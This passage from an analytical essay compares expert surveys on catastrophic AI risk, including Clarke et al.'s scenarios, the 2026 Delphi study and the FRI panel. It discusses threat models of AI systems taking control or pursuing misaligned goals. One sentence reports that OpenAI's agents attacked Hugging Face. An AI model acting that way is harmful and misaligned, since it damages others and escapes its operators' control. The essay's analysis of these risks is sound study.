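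The premise exercise, by contrast, points to a mechanism, the step at which a costly failure escapes correction. But this may be the same disagreement in another form. Someone who expects the world to change slowly will expect people to have time to recall a product, pass a law or switch a system off, and will therefore give the fifth premise a low probability. The 2070 deadline adds to the effect, because the premise is false if a takeover takes until 2150, even if that takeover is certain. The most plausible reading seems to be that a difference in outlook leads to different expectations about speed, and therefore to different answers about whether control can fail for good.

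The samples are too small to show whether the two sides mainly disagree about speed. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, and the premise exercise compared a group of superforecasters with a single author. A larger group of AI experts and superforecasters could test this by estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise with and without the 2070 deadline. If the superforecasters' figure rose most of the way to the experts' without the deadline, the disagreement would be mainly about speed. If it stayed near 5%, they would disagree about whether AI systems could ever take control from people who were trying to keep it.

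## Surveys that ask for the probability of each scenario

Carlsmith's six premises describe only one route to catastrophe. Other surveys list several scenarios and ask how likely each is, which cannot be inferred from the ESPAI concern ratings.

### How safety researchers divided the risk

If any group of experts shares a scenario, it should be the people who study the dangers of AI for a living. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. That is a response rate of 56%, far above ESPAI's. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

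| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
| Poor proxies | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future |
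| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe by their own deliberate actions |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind |

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. Because the question assumes the catastrophe, it separates how the disaster happens from how likely it is:

probability of a scenario = headline estimate × that scenario's share

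A researcher who puts the overall risk at 2% and attributes half of it to misuse gives that scenario a probability of 1%. So does a researcher who puts the overall risk at 20% and attributes a twentieth of it to misuse. They agree on the scenario's probability, but only the first considers misuse a main source of risk.

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual answers were far more lopsided, and the medians are close together partly because respondents who favoured different scenarios balanced each other out. About 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, which leaves at least 70% for the remaining three options. Each of the five scenarios had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For superintelligence, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or lower and another quarter answered 20% or higher.

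Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random.

In the first three scenarios, AI systems have the wrong goals. The median respondent gave these scenarios 50% in total, so even in the community best known for fearing such systems, a typical member thought other causes, taken together, were just as likely. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may still believe in that scenario but now expect another to happen first.

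When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, the team found only weak correlations. This suggests that respondents did not divide into a few well-defined camps. However, the survey told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have weakened the correlations.

Some of the disagreement may be about labels. Clarke and colleagues say that the scenarios overlap, and they describe the results only as signposts. If two countries at war gave AI systems control of their weapons, and the systems then pursued their own aims, one respondent might call it war and another influence-seeking. But labels can hardly explain why one expert gives a scenario 5% and another 70%. The high share for "other" also suggests disagreement, because most of the scenarios respondents described there had never appeared in public.

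### Twenty-four risks in three rounds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, released in June 2026 by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the University of Queensland. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Each expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Unlike ESPAI, the study therefore drew on people who specialise in risk, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

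The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The first round took place in September 2025 and the others in October and November. Between rounds, the team sent the experts charts of the ratings and each other's written reasons. Sharing these should remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition, while anonymity makes it easier to keep disagreeing with a famous colleague. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

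Experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields. On average they claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Environmental harm and weapons were therefore judged mostly by different people. Saeri and colleagues recognise that each group may also think its own subject unusually dangerous. Self-selection adds to the problem, since some participants volunteered through a public form and only 20% of the 826 invitees the team could track completed the survey.

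For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The expected severity is the average level, weighted by those points. An expert who puts 50 points on negligible and 50 on catastrophic gets an average of 3, and so does one who puts all 100 on the middle level, "substantial". These two experts expect very different futures, so the points on "catastrophic" are more useful here than the average.

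### What counted as a catastrophe

The top level covered ten kinds of harm. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilisation-scale harm such as a total surveillance state, the collapse of democracy worldwide or "authoritarian lock-in". A permanent dictatorship that killed few people is therefore clearly a catastrophe in this study, whereas ESPAI left respondents to decide whether it was disempowerment.

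These thresholds differ widely in severity. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, by Carlsmith's figures. The top level also includes threats to the existence of humanity. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year.

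An expert could put a risk at the top level by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that keeping the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year would be difficult with pragmatic measures. That is $100 billion over five years. Another expert rating the same risk might think only of deaths, or of whole populations losing their rights.

Press reports tended to present this mixture as a death toll. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. The experts gave about that figure for each of two risks, but it includes futures in which AI causes enormous financial losses and nobody dies.

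### The estimates with and without mitigation

Experts answered under two conditions. "Business as usual" assumed that governments and organisations would continue what they were doing but add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for six of the risks, with 95% intervals where Saeri and colleagues report them.

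| Risk | Experts in the field | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI systems with misaligned goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

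Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10% under business as usual. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%, namely the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

Misaligned goals rank well above false information here, the reverse of their order in the ESPAI concern ratings. But when Saeri and colleagues rank by expected severity, false information is in the top five and misaligned goals are not. Which danger seems to worry experts more can therefore depend on how a study scores its answers. False information probably makes the top five because of the middle levels of harm, since experts expect it to do a lot of damage but seldom to cause a catastrophe.

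The top row does not show whether experts expect misuse or misaligned goals to cause the harm. The weapons category covers only cases where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or skill at designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. The team notes that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could fit both categories. Some experts who contributed to the 21.5% figure may fear terrorists, while others may fear a system that nobody controls.

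With mitigation, the estimated probability roughly halves for misaligned goals but falls by less than two fifths for power centralization. One expert explained that the companies building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits, and technical safeguards do little about that. The team described the "pragmatic" measures only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. The difference therefore doesn't establish that experts consider misaligned goals the easier problem.

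The means also conceal wide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. Their intervals allow a rough estimate of how far. For power centralization the interval is 12.7 points wide, which implies a standard error of 12.7 / 3.92 ≈ 3.2 points. If all 80 experts in that field answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about

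3.2 × √80 ≈ 29 points

If one expert in five said 75% and the rest said 4%, the panel would have about the same mean and spread, so the 18% mean could be a figure that hardly any expert gave.

The written comments on misaligned goals show a similar split. Some experts thought the danger was unlikely but could develop very quickly if it arose, while others called it implausible with current kinds of AI systems. One attributed the harm to human values the model had absorbed rather than to goals of its own. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of feedback.

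### Eighteen risks of 10%

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years. The 10% was a level that each of eighteen separate risks reached, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is a different quantity. It can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, which was 21.5%. (Strictly, this holds only if the same people judge every risk.)

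How much higher it is depends on whether the catastrophes would happen together. Suppose each of the eighteen has a probability of exactly 10%. If they coincide completely, so that either all happen or none does, the chance of at least one is still 10%. If they are independent, each has a 90% chance of not happening whatever the others do, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The same estimates are therefore compatible with at least one catastrophe being either unlikely or likely. The probability could exceed 85%, and even reach 100%, if the catastrophes tended to occur in different futures. They cannot all be mutually exclusive, though, because eighteen probabilities of 10% add up to 180%.

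Saeri and colleagues warn against reading a high overall probability into their results. They did not ask for one, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Their own list gives good reason to agree. Imagine that a company in a race with its rivals releases a system with misaligned goals, that regulators fail to stop it, and that the system uses its skill in biology to kill millions. That single event would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities. If the eighteen risks really amounted to six independent dangers, each listed three times under different names, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

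1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The choice of six is arbitrary, but it shows how much a study's results depend on how finely it divides its subject. To find the overall figure, the team would have to ask each expert directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe, as ESPAI and the XPT do.

### A million deaths and a tenth of humanity

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 800 times the threshold in the Delphi study. AI experts in the XPT put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.35%, about a sixtieth of the 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for dangerous capabilities alone. The two figures are compatible because many disasters could kill a million people but far fewer than 800 million, and the Delphi figure also includes disasters that kill nobody. The Delphi figure is also a mean, whereas the XPT figure is a median.

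In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, asked again about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the ninth wave included questions about a catastrophe of this size from any source and about one "directly caused by AI". Separate questions covered smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies, so the panel separated several harms that the Delphi scale combined.

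The Greek news site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, reports the panel's medians from late spring 2026. The table lists them beside the XPT medians.

| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

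The experts' median for 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters' in 2022 but only about twice as high in 2026, almost entirely because the experts' figure was lower. The XPT had only 30 AI experts, all volunteers, and the 2026 panel is a different group, so the lower figure does not show that experts became less worried. The 2022 gap may partly reflect who volunteered.

Superforecasters changed their near-term forecasts the most. Their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though the time left until then had roughly halved. One would expect such a rise after AI progress had surprised them. They gave these answers before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

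Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that slower progress would make AI considerably safer. Insider.gr reports that both groups roughly doubled their probabilities when the institute told them to assume rapid progress, so the ratio between their estimates stayed about the same. If the groups differed only in the speed they expected, a shared assumption about speed should have brought their estimates together. The result suggests that part of the disagreement is about what fast progress would lead to, although "rapid" may have meant different things to the two groups.

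Participants said that engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear escalation set off by AI, or an AI system that turns on humanity could cause so many deaths. Some who gave low estimates thought the most plausible cause was human decisions, with AI playing a smaller part.

For those forecasters, as in the XPT, the estimate depends heavily on whether misuse counts as "caused by AI". Suppose one of them sees a 4% chance that people kill a tenth of humanity with the help of AI, and a 0.5% chance that an AI system does it by itself. If she thinks "directly" excludes misuse, she answers 0.5%. Otherwise, she answers about 4.5%. A low estimate can therefore come from someone who is quite worried about misuse but did not think the question covered it.

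### The danger experts would put first

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts which of the 24 risks concerned them most over the next five years. Experts could pick up to three, including risks outside their own fields. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%), followed by loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

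If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the leading choice did only about twice as well as chance. The percentages also limit how often two experts could have agreed. Squaring the share for each risk and adding up the squares gives the average number of choices that two randomly selected experts have in common. The five leading shares contribute

0.268² + 0.235² + 0.221² + 2 × 0.216² ≈ 0.27

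The other nineteen risks can add at most 0.39, since none got more votes than the fifth most popular one. Two experts therefore shared at most 0.66 choices on average, and at least a third of pairs had no choice in common. If the remaining votes were spread evenly across the nineteen risks, the average was about 0.45, and more than half of pairs had none in common.

The experts' answers look somewhat more scattered than they are because the list is long and some of its options overlap. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related, and an expert who chose weapons may have been thinking of the same engineered virus as one who chose dangerous capabilities.

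The choices also did not simply follow the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that respondents may consider things the scale leaves out, or that risks outside their own field stand out more to them. According to a University of Queensland statement (2026), experts also expected overreliance, false information and fraud to reshape business and society even without a catastrophe. A respondent's main concern may therefore differ from the scenario they think most likely to kill millions.

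In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The survey is almost certainly the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October. According to Playtech, 39.2% of respondents to that poll wanted slower development and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%.

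Cybernews asked respondents to name the greatest risk over the next ten years, but not to estimate its probability. The largest share, 37.9%, chose misuse, which included cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Structural effects, such as the concentration of power, economic disruption and weaker institutions, were chosen by 28.2%, and AI systems with misaligned goals by 20.4%.

With 103 respondents, misuse's lead over structural effects is only about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. Its lead over misaligned goals is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real, at least among the kind of researchers who answered. The order also depends on how the categories are defined. A government using AI to control its population could count as misuse or as a concentration of power, and moving a few such answers out of misuse would put structural effects first.

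In this poll, 30.4% of respondents thought a major risk from self-improving AI was very plausible within five years. A smaller share named misaligned goals as the greatest risk, so at least a tenth of the sample thought the self-improvement risk very plausible but named something other than misaligned goals as the greatest risk.
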